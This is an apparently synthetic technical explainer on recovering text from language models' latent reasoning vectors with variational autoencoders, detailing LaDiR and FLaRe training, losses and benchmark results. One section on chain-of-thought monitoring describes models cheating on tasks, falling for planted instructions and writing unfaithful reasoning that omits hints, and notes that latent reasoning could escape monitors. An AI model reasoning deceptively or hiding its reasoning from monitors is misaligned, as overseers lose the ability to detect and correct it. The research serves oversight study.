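# Decoding a Language Model's Latent Reasoning with a Variational Autoencoder

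## Latent reasoning and the variational autoencoder

In latent reasoning, a large language model works through a problem in vectors (lists of numbers) and puts only the answer into words. Models more commonly use written reasoning, better known as chain of thought, in which they write out the steps in ordinary text before answering. Latent reasoning takes less compute because a few vectors can replace a long stretch of text, but it leaves no written steps for a person to read.

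A variational autoencoder (VAE) can recover some of the text. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder that turns an input into vectors and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. Researchers train the pair on written reasoning, then train a language model to reason in the same kind of vectors, so that the decoder can turn the model's vectors into text. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that works this way, and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) presents another, called FLaRe.

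### Written reasoning and latent thoughts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it passes a vector up through a stack of layers, and the top layer's output is called the hidden state. An output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token and feeds it back to the model as the next input. In written reasoning, the model repeats this loop to write out the steps of a solution before the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, give the example of a man who writes 20 pages a day and has three 400-page books to write. A model trained to reason in bare equations produces 3\*400=1200, then 1200/20=60, then the answer, 60. Reasoning written only as equations is called a symbolic trace.

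*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.6% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, when it wrote out its reasoning steps and 30.9% when it answered at once. The steps help because information moves only upward through the layers within a single pass, which limits how many operations the model can carry out one after another. A result that emerges near the top can get back to the bottom only as a token, so the text serves as the model's working memory as well as its explanation.

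Using a chain of thought as memory takes a lot of computation. A chain can run to thousands of tokens, and the model spends nearly the same computation on each, although many of them only keep the sentence grammatical. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, and their solution started much of the current work on latent reasoning.

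A latent thought is one or more continuous vectors that a model uses in place of written reasoning. In Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, the model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input instead of converting it into a token. Training begins with complete written solutions, and each stage replaces one more written step with vectors until no written steps remain.

CODI keeps the same feedback loop but changes the training. One model serves as both teacher and student. As teacher it learns to write out the steps, and as student it produces six vectors and then the answer. A penalty pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon just before the answer.

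Shen and colleagues report that CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K with GPT-2, a very small model by present standards. Written reasoning scored 44.1%, Coconut 34.1% and no reasoning 19.1%. With the Llama model, CODI was further behind written reasoning, at 55.6% against 61.6%, but ran about 2.7 times as fast. On school arithmetic, then, CODI saves time with a modest loss of accuracy.

Neither method gives a reason to expect that a particular vector corresponds to a particular sentence. Hao and colleagues state that their training objective rewards a latent thought for helping to predict the rest of the solution, not for compressing the step it replaced. CODI supervises the answer and the hidden state just before it, but not the earlier latent vectors. Researchers can still try vocabulary projection, which lists the tokens that the model's output layer scores highest for a vector, but the vectors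 were not trained to be readable this way.

### Why readable reasoning matters

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes the best-known case for keeping a model's reasoning in text. It proposes that developers run an automated monitor over the written reasoning to flag signs of intended misbehaviour, so that someone can block or review the action. Models that cheat on a task or fall for a planted instruction often reveal this in their reasoning, where researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack".

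Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. The first is that a model may tend to think out loud, which helps but could change with training. The second, stronger reason is that a hard enough problem takes more serial steps than a model can do in a single pass, so some of the reasoning has to go through the text. People are likely to understand that text because the model was pretrained on human writing.

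The argument from necessity depends on text being the only route from the model's last layer back to its first. Coconut and CODI add a second route that carries no text. Korbak and colleagues list latent reasoning among the developments that could end the opportunity to monitor reasoning, because such models might never need to put their thoughts into language. Conventional models may be moving in the same direction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models are increasingly able to work without written reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring it, though its experiments suggest that training can help preserve monitorability.

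Written reasoning is an imperfect standard because it is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't state the reasoning the answer depends on. The usual test adds a hint to the question, such as a user's suggested answer, and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, frequently didn't mention the hints that had changed their answers. Faithfulness was as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found frontier models contradicting themselves. For instance, a model may answer yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and give reasoning for each.

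Researchers disagree about how bad this is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for the hint's wording can mislead. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models and found that faithfulness and monitorability did not always occur together. On a task about security flaws, they had evidence that internal states influenced the output, yet a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common label. On a task with hints from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven different analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

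Text decoded from a latent thought is exposed to all of these troubles, and to the extra one that a second network wrote it.

### From the autoencoder to the variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder compresses data. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) define it in *Mathematics of Data Science* as an encoder $f$, which maps a data point $x$ with $d$ numbers to a code with $k$ numbers, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$, and a decoder $g$, which maps the code back. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of $\|x - g(f(x))\|^2$, the squared distance between the original and its reconstruction. Because the decoder receives only the $k$ numbers in the code, the encoder learns to keep the information most useful for reconstructing $x$.

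This loss doesn't constrain where the codes lie. They can form isolated clusters with empty regions between them, and a point from an empty region decodes to nonsense. This doesn't matter for compressing files, because every vector the decoder receives comes from the encoder. But in latent reasoning, a model given a new question has no written solution to encode, so it has to produce a vector from the question alone. At best, that vector will be near the code the encoder would have given for a good solution, and the decoder has to decode it properly despite the difference.

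Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational version in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, for reasons that had nothing to do with language models: they wanted an efficient way to fit probabilistic models with hidden variables. Their encoder gives a region in place of a point. For each input it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every dimension of the code, and the code is a random draw from the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that these describe:

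$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ means multiplication dimension by dimension. This form keeps the randomness in $\epsilon$, so training can still compute how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would alter the loss. The decoder also receives a slightly different $z$ each time an input is repeated, so it has to learn to rebuild that input from any nearby $z$.

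The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

In this formula, $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, and $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original input given $z$. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. For text, it adds up how improbable each correct token is under the decoder.

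The right-hand part is the KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It penalises codes for departing from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. With Gaussians it reduces to a simple sum, to which each dimension contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A dimension with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ adds nothing to the KL term. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2 units, and keeping the mean at 0 but narrowing $\sigma$ to 0.1 adds about 1.8. The term therefore penalizes the two changes that would bring the gaps back. Without it, the encoder could shrink every region almost to a point and scatter the points far apart, which would make the model an ordinary autoencoder again.

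Weighting the KL term too heavily is also bad. The penalty is lowest when the encoder gives every input the same standard Gaussian, and such a code carries no information about the input. *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization* (2026) describes this failure, known as posterior collapse, in which the KL term falls to zero and the decoder reconstructs the data using almost nothing from the code.

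The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. Kingma and Welling's loss has $\beta = 1$, the value at which minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) made the weight adjustable in *β-VAE*. They worked with images and wanted values above 1, which pushed separate dimensions of the code to track separate features, such as the lighting on a face or the width of a chair. They warned that the extra pressure could remove fine detail from the reconstruction. Kang and colleagues note the same trade-off for LaDiR. It is harsher for reasoning, because a loss of detail that would slightly blur a portrait may change a digit in 9\*2=18. A weight below 1 protects the detail and guards against collapse, but it constrains the codes' positions less.

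### Three questions about a decoded thought

Suppose a child has nine packets of two stickers and three loose ones. A latent reasoning model answers 21, and the decoder, given the latent thought, outputs 9\*2=18 followed by 18+3=21. Three things must be true before we can conclude that the model multiplied and then added, and any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

The vectors might hold both equations in the reasoning step, or only the number 21. The standard test is to encode reasoning texts that the VAE did not see in training and count how many it reconstructs exactly. A high count shows that the encoder's vectors can hold the steps, but it does not show that a vector the model generated itself, with no text to encode, holds them too.

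The decoded text may not match what the latent vector encodes. In LaDiR and FLaRe, the decoder is itself a pretrained language model, so it can write plausible arithmetic with very little information from the vector. If the vector encoded only 18+3=21, the decoder could add 9\*2=18 because solutions usually contain a line like that, and a decoder that also reads the question could take the 9 and the 2 from there. The decoder could also leave out information that the vector does encode. Because it has learned to write ordinary worked solutions, it might have no way to express a rival answer or a trace of some hint in the question.

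LaDiR and FLaRe save computation by producing their answers from the latent thought without decoding it. The decoded text is therefore a side product, and the model could have reached 21 directly from the question, without relying on the latent thought. Other latent reasoning models may also bypass their latent thoughts. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped the latent reasoning of Coconut and CODI early on two sets of logic puzzles and found that the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts. On arithmetic, the models needed at least some of them.

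Settling this last question requires changing the vectors, not just reading them, and checking whether the model's answer changes. Ouali and colleagues alter one number in a question, take the latent thought the model generates for the altered version, and insert it into the original. If the model uses the thought, it should now give the answer to the altered question.

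## Encoding a reasoning step and decoding it back

LaDiR and FLaRe both build their autoencoders from pretrained language models. These models normally take tokens as input and produce tokens as output, so the encoder needs a way to output a few vectors instead, and the decoder needs a way to take those vectors as input. Both systems handle this in much the same way, but LaDiR encodes a single sentence in each code, while FLaRe encodes a whole solution written as equations.

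### LaDiR: one code per sentence

Kang and colleagues train on about 585,000 worked solutions to maths problems. They cut each solution at the phrase "The answer is", treat everything before it as the reasoning, and split that into sentences. A prose solution to the sticker problem might have two sentences: "Nine packets of two stickers make 9\*2=18" and "With the three loose ones, that is 18+3=21". Each sentence goes through the autoencoder separately and gets its own block of vectors.

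The encoder starts as a copy of a pretrained model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in the maths experiments, and training adjusts all of its weights. Its input is the sentence's tokens followed by four learned vectors that don't represent any word. These vectors come last because a standard language model's hidden state at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the hidden states at the last four positions can contain information from the whole sentence. Two linear projections (multiplications by a learned matrix) turn the final hidden state at each of these four positions into 512 means and 512 variances. Sampling from them gives a code of four vectors with 512 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers per sentence. Sentences average 22 tokens.

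*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023) had already used a similar layout to shorten long prompts. It appends learned "memory tokens" to a text, keeps only the encoder's outputs at those positions, and gives them to an unmodified language model in place of the text.

A code like this uses fewer positions than the text it replaces but takes more storage. Choosing 22 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 373 bits, while 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each take 32,768. Producing four positions instead of 22 saves computation, although the reasoning model has to go over those four several times, which offsets part of the saving.

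LaDiR's decoder is the same pretrained model with its weights frozen, and it must reconstruct the sentence from the four sampled vectors. Training therefore changes only the encoder, which must learn to produce vectors that lead the frozen model to generate that sentence. Kang and colleagues chose this design to keep the vectors aligned with the meanings that the language model already represents.

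The decoder works on each block without the question or the other blocks. In one example from Kang and colleagues, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers, and the reasoning takes four blocks. The last block decodes to a sentence that adds 3, 4 and 0 to get 7. The 3 and the 4 are results from earlier blocks, so the last block's vectors have to encode them again, along with Billy's name and the fact that he sells DVDs.

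The decoder is trained with teacher forcing, the usual way to train a language model. At each position it receives the code and all the correct tokens so far, and predicts the next one. This affects what the encoder learns to store. In "9\*2=18", the code has to supply the 9 because the earlier tokens don't determine it. But a good language model can predict the 18 from "9\*2=" without the code, so storing the 18 barely reduces the loss. A correct result in the decoded text may therefore come from the decoder's own arithmetic.

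Kang and colleagues give the size of a block as four vectors in their table of settings but as six in their description of the maths experiments. Four is probably right for the main results. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they compare block layouts, and the layout with one sentence in four vectors scores 84.2% on GSM8K, the same as the headline score.

### FLaRe: one code for the whole solution

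Ouali and colleagues encode a complete symbolic trace at once. For the sticker problem, the encoder reads 9\*2=18 and 18+3=21, followed by eight learned vectors, and its final hidden states at those eight positions give the means and variances. The code always has eight vectors of 512 numbers each, 4,096 numbers in total, whether the trace has one step or six.

This code is large for the data. The symbolic traces have a median length of 21 tokens, and 90% of them have fewer than 35, so FLaRe uses about twice as many numbers for a typical solution as LaDiR uses for a sentence of the same length. Ouali and colleagues also built a version whose code could grow to 12 or 16 vectors for longer traces, but it brought no gain on traces this short. LaDiR can add blocks as the reasoning gets longer, which may matter more on harder problems.

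FLaRe's encoder is a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and its decoder is the three-billion-parameter version. Ouali and colleagues train both, then freeze them before training the reasoning model. They train the autoencoder in two stages, first with 32 vectors for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on maths solutions in prose, then with eight vectors for ten more epochs on the symbolic traces.

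The decoder has two routes back to text. Its training set consists of about 367,000 solutions, each in two versions, a symbolic trace and a prose account of the same steps. On the symbolic route, the decoder receives the code and a learned marker, and has to write the equations. On the language route it also receives the question, and has to write the prose. The encoder reads only the symbolic version in either case. Writing $r_{\text{sym}}$ for the symbolic trace, $r_{\text{lang}}$ for the prose and $q$ for the question, the loss is

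$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|r_{\text{sym}})}\left[-\log p(r_{\text{sym}} \mid z) - \log p(r_{\text{lang}} \mid z, q)\right] + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid r_{\text{sym}}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

This is the ordinary VAE loss with a reconstruction error for each route, weighted equally. (The $q$ in $q(z \mid r_{\text{sym}})$ is the encoder's distribution, as before, and not the question.)

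The language route needs the question because a symbolic trace leaves out what the numbers refer to. In one of the published pairs, Lucy's orange trees produce four oranges each, an orange sells for $2, and she wants to earn $80. The symbolic trace is 4\*2=8, then 80/8=10, then 10. It doesn't show whether the 8 is a number of oranges or dollars. The prose version includes the fact that each tree earns Lucy $8, which a decoder can only work out from the question.

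The prose is easier to read, but the equations are better evidence of the model's reasoning because a decoder on the symbolic route doesn't see the question and so can't copy numbers from it. Ouali and colleagues use the symbolic route to measure the accuracy of decoded answers.

Equations also leave out anything that isn't mathematics. If the written reasoning included a remark that the user seemed to be hoping for 21, the conversion to equations would remove it before the trace reached the encoder. Ouali and colleagues extend the notation somewhat for datasets that contain only prose. They use a language model to split each solution into elementary steps and rewrite each step in symbols, which can include inequalities, definitions and separate cases as well as sums. Before this conversion, they filter out solutions that backtrack. The standard FLaRe autoencoder doesn't use these extra traces,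 but the same filter would hinder anyone studying how a model revises its reasoning.

### Damaging the data on purpose

The reasoning model's vectors will rarely match a code exactly, and an autoencoder trained only on exact codes may decode nearby vectors badly, even if it reconstructs its training texts perfectly.

Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, tested this on Cosmos, a system that generates ordinary text by producing codes and decoding them. They blended the codes of two random texts in varying proportions, added noise, had the generator remove it, and decoded the result. They used GPT-2 to score how natural the decoded text was. The scores worsened as the blend moved away from either original, and did so much faster for an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct than for one also trained with damaged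 inputs and codes.

LaDiR and FLaRe apply the same idea to reasoning. Both replace random tokens in the encoder's input and add noise to the code. FLaRe also blanks out parts of the code.

Token substitution replaces each input token, with probability 0.3, by a random one from the vocabulary, but the decoder must still produce the clean text. A 22-token sentence loses six or seven tokens on average. If the 2 in 9\*2=18 becomes "harbour", the encoder can still recover it from the 9 and the 18, and if the 18 is replaced too, the next equation in the sticker trace contains another copy. Kang and colleagues intend this to make the code represent a sentence's meaning, regardless of its exact wording. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) gives another reason, which is that damaging the input implicitly encourages similar texts to have similar codes. Two sentences that differ in one word look alike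 once that word is replaced, so the encoder has little basis for placing their codes far apart.

This substitution is riskier for arithmetic than for ordinary prose. A hotel review keeps its meaning if "awful" becomes "terrible", but changing 9\*2=18 to 9\*3=27 changes the answer, even though the two texts are very similar. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of substitution in *PLANNER*, an earlier text generator that shares two authors with LaDiR. They found that the substitution rate affects both smoothness and exact reconstruction, so the rate has to balance the two. An encoder that learns to repair damaged input might also correct real mistakes in the reasoning. If it treated the 17 in 9\*2=17 as damage, it could encode 18, and the decoded text would not show the original mistake.

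Noise on the code prepares the decoder for near misses more directly. A VAE already adds noise when it samples a code, but the encoder sets the amount through $\sigma$ and can shrink it almost to nothing. LaDiR and FLaRe therefore add more noise, in an amount that the encoder doesn't control. Kang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the code. Ouali and colleagues alter half of the codes, replacing $z$ by

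$$z' = 0.7\,z + \sqrt{1 - 0.7^2}\;\xi \approx 0.7\,z + 0.71\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

If the numbers in $z$ have variance 1, so do those in the decoder's input $z'$, because 0.49 of the variance comes from the code and 0.51 from the noise.

To reconstruct the text despite the noise, the autoencoder has to give each text a broad region of vectors that all decode to it. In LaDiR the decoder is frozen, so only the encoder can adapt to the noise, while in FLaRe both can. Ouali and colleagues report that without such noise, neighbouring codes decode to different traces, so a vector close to the right code may decode to a trace with the same plan but different values. In the sticker problem, the decoded text might still multiply and then add, but with the wrong number of stickers per packet, and a reader would see a plausible mistake that the model had not made.

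Dropout, which only FLaRe uses, sets parts of the code to zero with probability 0.4. Ouali and colleagues took it from Meshchaninov and colleagues, who zero individual numbers within the vectors because there are so few vectors that losing a whole one would remove too much information. If a single number in the code distinguished a 9 from an 8, zeroing it would erase the digit, so the encoder has to spread each piece of information over many numbers.

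There is some direct evidence that dropout helps with near misses. Meshchaninov and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the codes of real texts, and their decoder still rebuilt the texts almost perfectly. The two training changes that contributed most to this were dropout and an extra loss that kept the decoder's internal vectors from growing too large. However, their texts were ordinary prose, and they scored the match by overlapping words and phrases, so a wrong digit would barely change the score. For reasoning, the closest evidence is that FLaRe's direct answers became less accurate when Ouali and colleagues removed any one of the three corruptions.

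The main settings of the two autoencoders are as follows.

| | LaDiR | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|
| Text in one code | One sentence, 22 tokens on average | One symbolic trace, median 21 tokens |
| Size of the code | 4 × 512 (6 × 512 elsewhere in the paper) | 8 × 512 |
| Encoder | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned |
| Decoder | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned |
| Decoder's input | Code | Code, or code and question |
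| Token substitution | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.3 |
| Noise on the code | Standard deviation 3 | 0.7 × code + 0.71 × noise, on half of the codes |
| Dropout on the code | None | Probability 0.4 |
| KL weight β | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

### Why the KL term has so little weight

In a textbook VAE, the KL term keeps the codes close together and their regions wide. LaDiR and FLaRe both multiply the term by 0.00001, which nearly removes it. A worked example for one LaDiR block shows why a weight of 1 would fail.

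Suppose that the encoder gives every dimension a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. These values are only an illustration and don't come from Kang and colleagues. They describe a fairly precise code, in which the two possible means are 20 standard deviations apart. By the formula for the KL term, each dimension contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1^2 + 0.1^2 - 1 - \ln 0.1^2\right) \approx 2.31 \text{ nats}$$

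A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The block has 2,048 dimensions, so its KL term comes to about 4,726 nats.

The reconstruction error is also in nats, so the two are directly comparable. A decoder that assigned equal probability to all 128,000 tokens would have an error of $\ln 128{,}000 \approx 11.76$ nats per token, or about 259 nats for the 22 tokens of the block. A perfect code would remove all of that error. It would reduce a pretrained language model's error by less, because the model can predict many of the tokens without a code.

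At $\beta = 1$, the encoder would incur a penalty of 4,726 nats to reduce the reconstruction error by at most 259 nats. Training would therefore push it to make most dimensions uninformative. It could keep about 112 dimensions as precise as those in the example before the penalty exceeded 259 nats. With all 2,048 in use, the penalty exceeds the largest possible reduction unless $\beta$ is below about 0.055. At $\beta = 0.00001$, the penalty is 0.05 nats, which is negligible next to the reconstruction error of a single badly predicted token. With six vectors per block, the penalty would be 0.07 nats.

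The failure at $\beta = 1$ is posterior collapse, which researchers had seen in text VAEs long before work on latent reasoning. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) addressed it by raising the KL weight from zero during training and by hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder, so that it had to rely on the code. The token substitution in LaDiR and FLaRe differs because it corrupts the encoder's input.

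*Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) found that a very small KL weight makes the model more deterministic and leaves the KL term with no role in training. In the example, widening every standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 would lower the weighted KL term by only 0.04 nats. If the wider regions made the correct sentence even 4% less probable under the decoder, the loss would rise, so training would keep the regions narrow. FLaRe weakens the term further by applying no penalty when the KL divergence is below 2 nats, an allowance known as free bits.

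The smoothness therefore has to come mostly from the corruptions, especially the added noise. In the example, the encoder's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise that Kang and colleagues add is 30 times larger than that, and three times larger than the means. The decoder can still recover the sentence if the encoder repeats the same information across many of the 2,048 numbers, because the random errors then largely cancel out.

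The encoder could also reduce the harm from the added noise by using larger means. Even a tiny KL weight somewhat discourages this, because the KL term grows with the square of the mean. If the means in the example were 30 instead of 1, the weighted KL term would rise from 0.05 to about 9 nats, enough to matter during training. The KL term thus limits how far the codes can spread, and the added noise makes each region wide relative to that spread.

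Because the weight is so small, the codes need not have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so Ouali and colleagues rescale them afterwards. They run 20,000 training examples through the encoder and compute the average and standard deviation of the encoder's means in each dimension. They then subtract that average and divide by that standard deviation. The reasoning model learns to produce vectors on this standard scale, and the program converts them back before decoding. The rescaling corrects the position and spread of each dimension separately, but it doesn't fill the gaps between codes. The corruptions cover only the neighbourhood of each code, so the decoder has had no training on vectors far from every code.

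## Generating thoughts that the decoder can read

LaDiR and FLaRe both use flow matching to produce vectors close enough to a code for the decoder to read. Flow matching trains a network to move random noise step by step to a point in a target distribution, which here is the distribution of codes for worked solutions. *Meta Flow Matching* (2024) traces the method to three groups who proposed it independently in 2022.

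### From noise to a code

Each training example pairs a question $q$ with the code $\bar z$ of its written solution. The program draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the code and mixes the two in a random proportion $t$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar z, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the clean code. In between, it moves along a straight line at the constant velocity $\bar z - \epsilon$. (Kang and colleagues run time the other way, with the noise at $t=1$, which only reverses the signs.) The reasoning model reads the question, the time and the mixture, and learns to predict the velocity:

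$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| v_\theta(z_t, t, q) - (\bar z - \epsilon) \right\|^2\right]$$

At inference there is no code to mix in. The model starts from pure noise and takes $S$ equal steps, predicting a new velocity before each one:

$$z_{t+1/S} = z_t + \tfrac{1}{S}\, v_\theta(z_t, t, q)$$

The final vectors are the generated thought.

Many combinations of noise and code give the same mixture, so the model can't recover the original pair from the mixture alone. It minimizes the squared error by predicting the average velocity of the possible pairs, which is also the velocity needed for generation. As *StocBench* (2026) explains, Lipman and colleagues showed that training on single pairs has the same optimum as training on the flow that carries the whole noise distribution onto the data.

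The model can't reliably jump from noise to a code in one step, though, because it predicts an average velocity. Suppose the training data contains two equally common solutions to the sticker problem, one beginning 9\*2=18 and the other 2\*9=18, and their codes in one dimension are 1 and −1. If the noise in that dimension is 0.5, the two possible velocities are 0.5 and −1.5, and the model predicts their average, −0.5. A single full step would end at 0, halfway between the codes, where the decoder may produce nonsense.

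After a shorter step, the model predicts again from a new position, which gives some evidence about which code it is heading for. A perfectly trained model would end at 0.46 with two steps and almost exactly at 1 with four. If it started from −0.5, it would end at −1 instead, so the starting noise determines the solution. *GenSBI* (2026), which applies flow matching to statistical inference, cites this averaging as the reason 10 to 50 steps are typical even though each training path is straight.

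Kang and colleagues compared flow matching with direct prediction of the code, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The decoded equations solved 46.0% of the puzzles with direct prediction and 73.5% with flow matching. Countdown puzzles often have several solutions, so averaging probably lowers accuracy a lot on them.

Both systems also exaggerate the influence of the question, a technique called classifier-free guidance. In FLaRe's training, the program hides the question in a tenth of the examples, so the model also learns a velocity that suits solutions in general, $v_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$. At inference the model predicts both velocities and combines them:

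$$\tilde v = v_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\left[v_\theta(z_t, t, q) - v_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

LaDiR and FLaRe both set $w = 4$. If one component of the velocity is 0.2 without the question and 0.3 with it, the model uses 0.6. Each step takes two passes through the model, one with the question and one without.

### Direct and decoded answers

Once the thought is complete, it stays in the model's input. The program adds a marker for the start of the answer, and the same model writes the answer token by token, without using the VAE decoder. The model trains on both the flow-matching loss and a next-token loss on the answer, with the flow-matching loss weighted five times as heavily. The same network therefore predicts velocities at some positions and tokens at others.

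Each generated thought can thus give two answers. The reasoning model writes the direct answer from its latent thought. The decoded answer is the one in the text that the VAE decoder writes from the same thought. If the decoded text for the sticker problem ends with 18+3=21, the decoded answer is 21, regardless of the model's direct answer.

Ouali and colleagues use the decoded answer only for analysis and for checking thoughts during training, and they consider it a more lenient measure than the reasoning model's own answer. The decoder writes token by token, so it can turn a vector near a code into a well-formed solution, while the reasoning model has to get the answer directly from the imperfect vector. The reasoning model does have access to the question, though, which the decoder lacks when it writes equations.

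### LaDiR's blocks and its second stage of training

LaDiR generates a thought one block at a time. For the sticker problem, it would start with a block of noise after the question and denoise it into something close to the code for "Nine packets of two stickers make 9\*2=18". That block then stays fixed while the model generates the next one from fresh noise. Each vector can use information from every other vector in its block and from earlier blocks, but not from later ones.

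At the end of each block, a small classifier on top of the model predicts whether another block or the answer comes next. It learns this from the number of sentences in the training solutions. Each additional block needs its own full set of denoising steps.

Kang and colleagues train the reasoning model in two stages. In stage 1, as the model learns to produce each block and the answer, the earlier blocks it reads are the encoder's exact codes for their sentences. At inference, it reads blocks it generated itself. If the first block is slightly wrong, the model produces the second from an input unlike any in training, and the errors can accumulate.

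Stage 2 trains the model on blocks it generates itself. The model generates as many blocks as the written solution has sentences, then answers from them. Each block takes 10 denoising steps instead of 50 to save computation. Training backpropagates the answer's error through all of these steps, so it adjusts both how the model generates thoughts and how it reads them. The flow-matching loss remains to prevent the vectors from collapsing, a problem Hao and colleagues encountered when they trained Coconut without its gradual stages.

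LaDiR averaged 43.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.3% for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on written reasoning. (The seven scores listed for written reasoning actually average 41.0%.) Coconut averaged 31.9% and CODI 34.3%. LaDiR did no better than written reasoning on GSM8K (84.8% against 84.9%), but it scored higher on other sets, such as competition problems (46.2% against 43.8%) and school mathematics from DeepMind (52.3% against 48.4%). The largest difference, 4.2 points, was on a set of only 30 exam questions, so it amounts to about one question.

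Without stage 2, the average was only 27.9%, and the GSM8K score fell to 57.8%. In stage 2, the model begins to read its own thoughts and to receive answer gradients through them. Kang and colleagues don't separate the effects of these two changes.

LaDiR isn't both faster and more accurate than written reasoning. On the competition problems, LaDiR with 10 steps took about as long per question as written reasoning (4.9 seconds against 4.7) and scored about the same (42.9% against 43.1%). With 30 steps it scored 44.9% but took 14.8 seconds. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised its average over the seven benchmarks by 9.8 points, so LaDiR may well be less accurate overall than written reasoning when it runs at the same speed.

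### FLaRe's training on imperfect thoughts

FLaRe starts with eight vectors of noise and transforms them together into a code for the whole solution, so the number of steps doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. Ouali and colleagues mostly use a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the reasoning model and also train it in two stages.

In stage 1, FLaRe trains mainly on mixtures that are mostly noise. LaDiR draws $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, whereas half of FLaRe's draws are below 0.12 and more than 99% are below 0.5. At $t = 0.9$ the code is almost fully visible, so the model can find the velocity by removing the remaining noise, without working on the problem. At $t = 0.1$ it has to rely much more on the question, as it will at the start of inference. Drawing $t$ evenly gave the worst results of the distributions Ouali and colleagues tried.

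They also train the model to answer from imperfect thoughts. Running all the steps for every training example would be slow, so they estimate the finished thought from a single mixture by following the predicted velocity to the end:

$$\hat z = z_t + (1-t)\,\tilde v$$

The model answers from this rough estimate in half of the examples and from a true code mixed with up to 30% noise in the other half. Direct answers were 53.3% correct with this combination, against 45.7% when the model trained only on exact codes. The accuracy of decoded answers hardly changed (57.3% against 57.2%), which suggests that the thoughts were no better and that the model had just learned to read them.

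More varied solutions also improved the thoughts. Most training questions had only one symbolic trace, so the model had to map every noise sample to the same code. Ouali and colleagues had a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, write more solutions and kept 216,000 of them. Adding these raised the accuracy of direct answers from 51.9% to 54.0% and that of decoded answers from 56.7% to 59.7%. Adding questions in a different style lowered both.

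Stage 2 uses 100,000 new questions with known answers but no written solutions. For each question, the model generates eight thoughts from different noise. The frozen decoder turns each thought into a symbolic trace, and the program keeps the traces whose final number matches the known answer. The encoder then turns each distinct trace back into a code, which becomes a new target for flow matching. At the start of stage 2, about two thirds of the questions had at least one correct trace.

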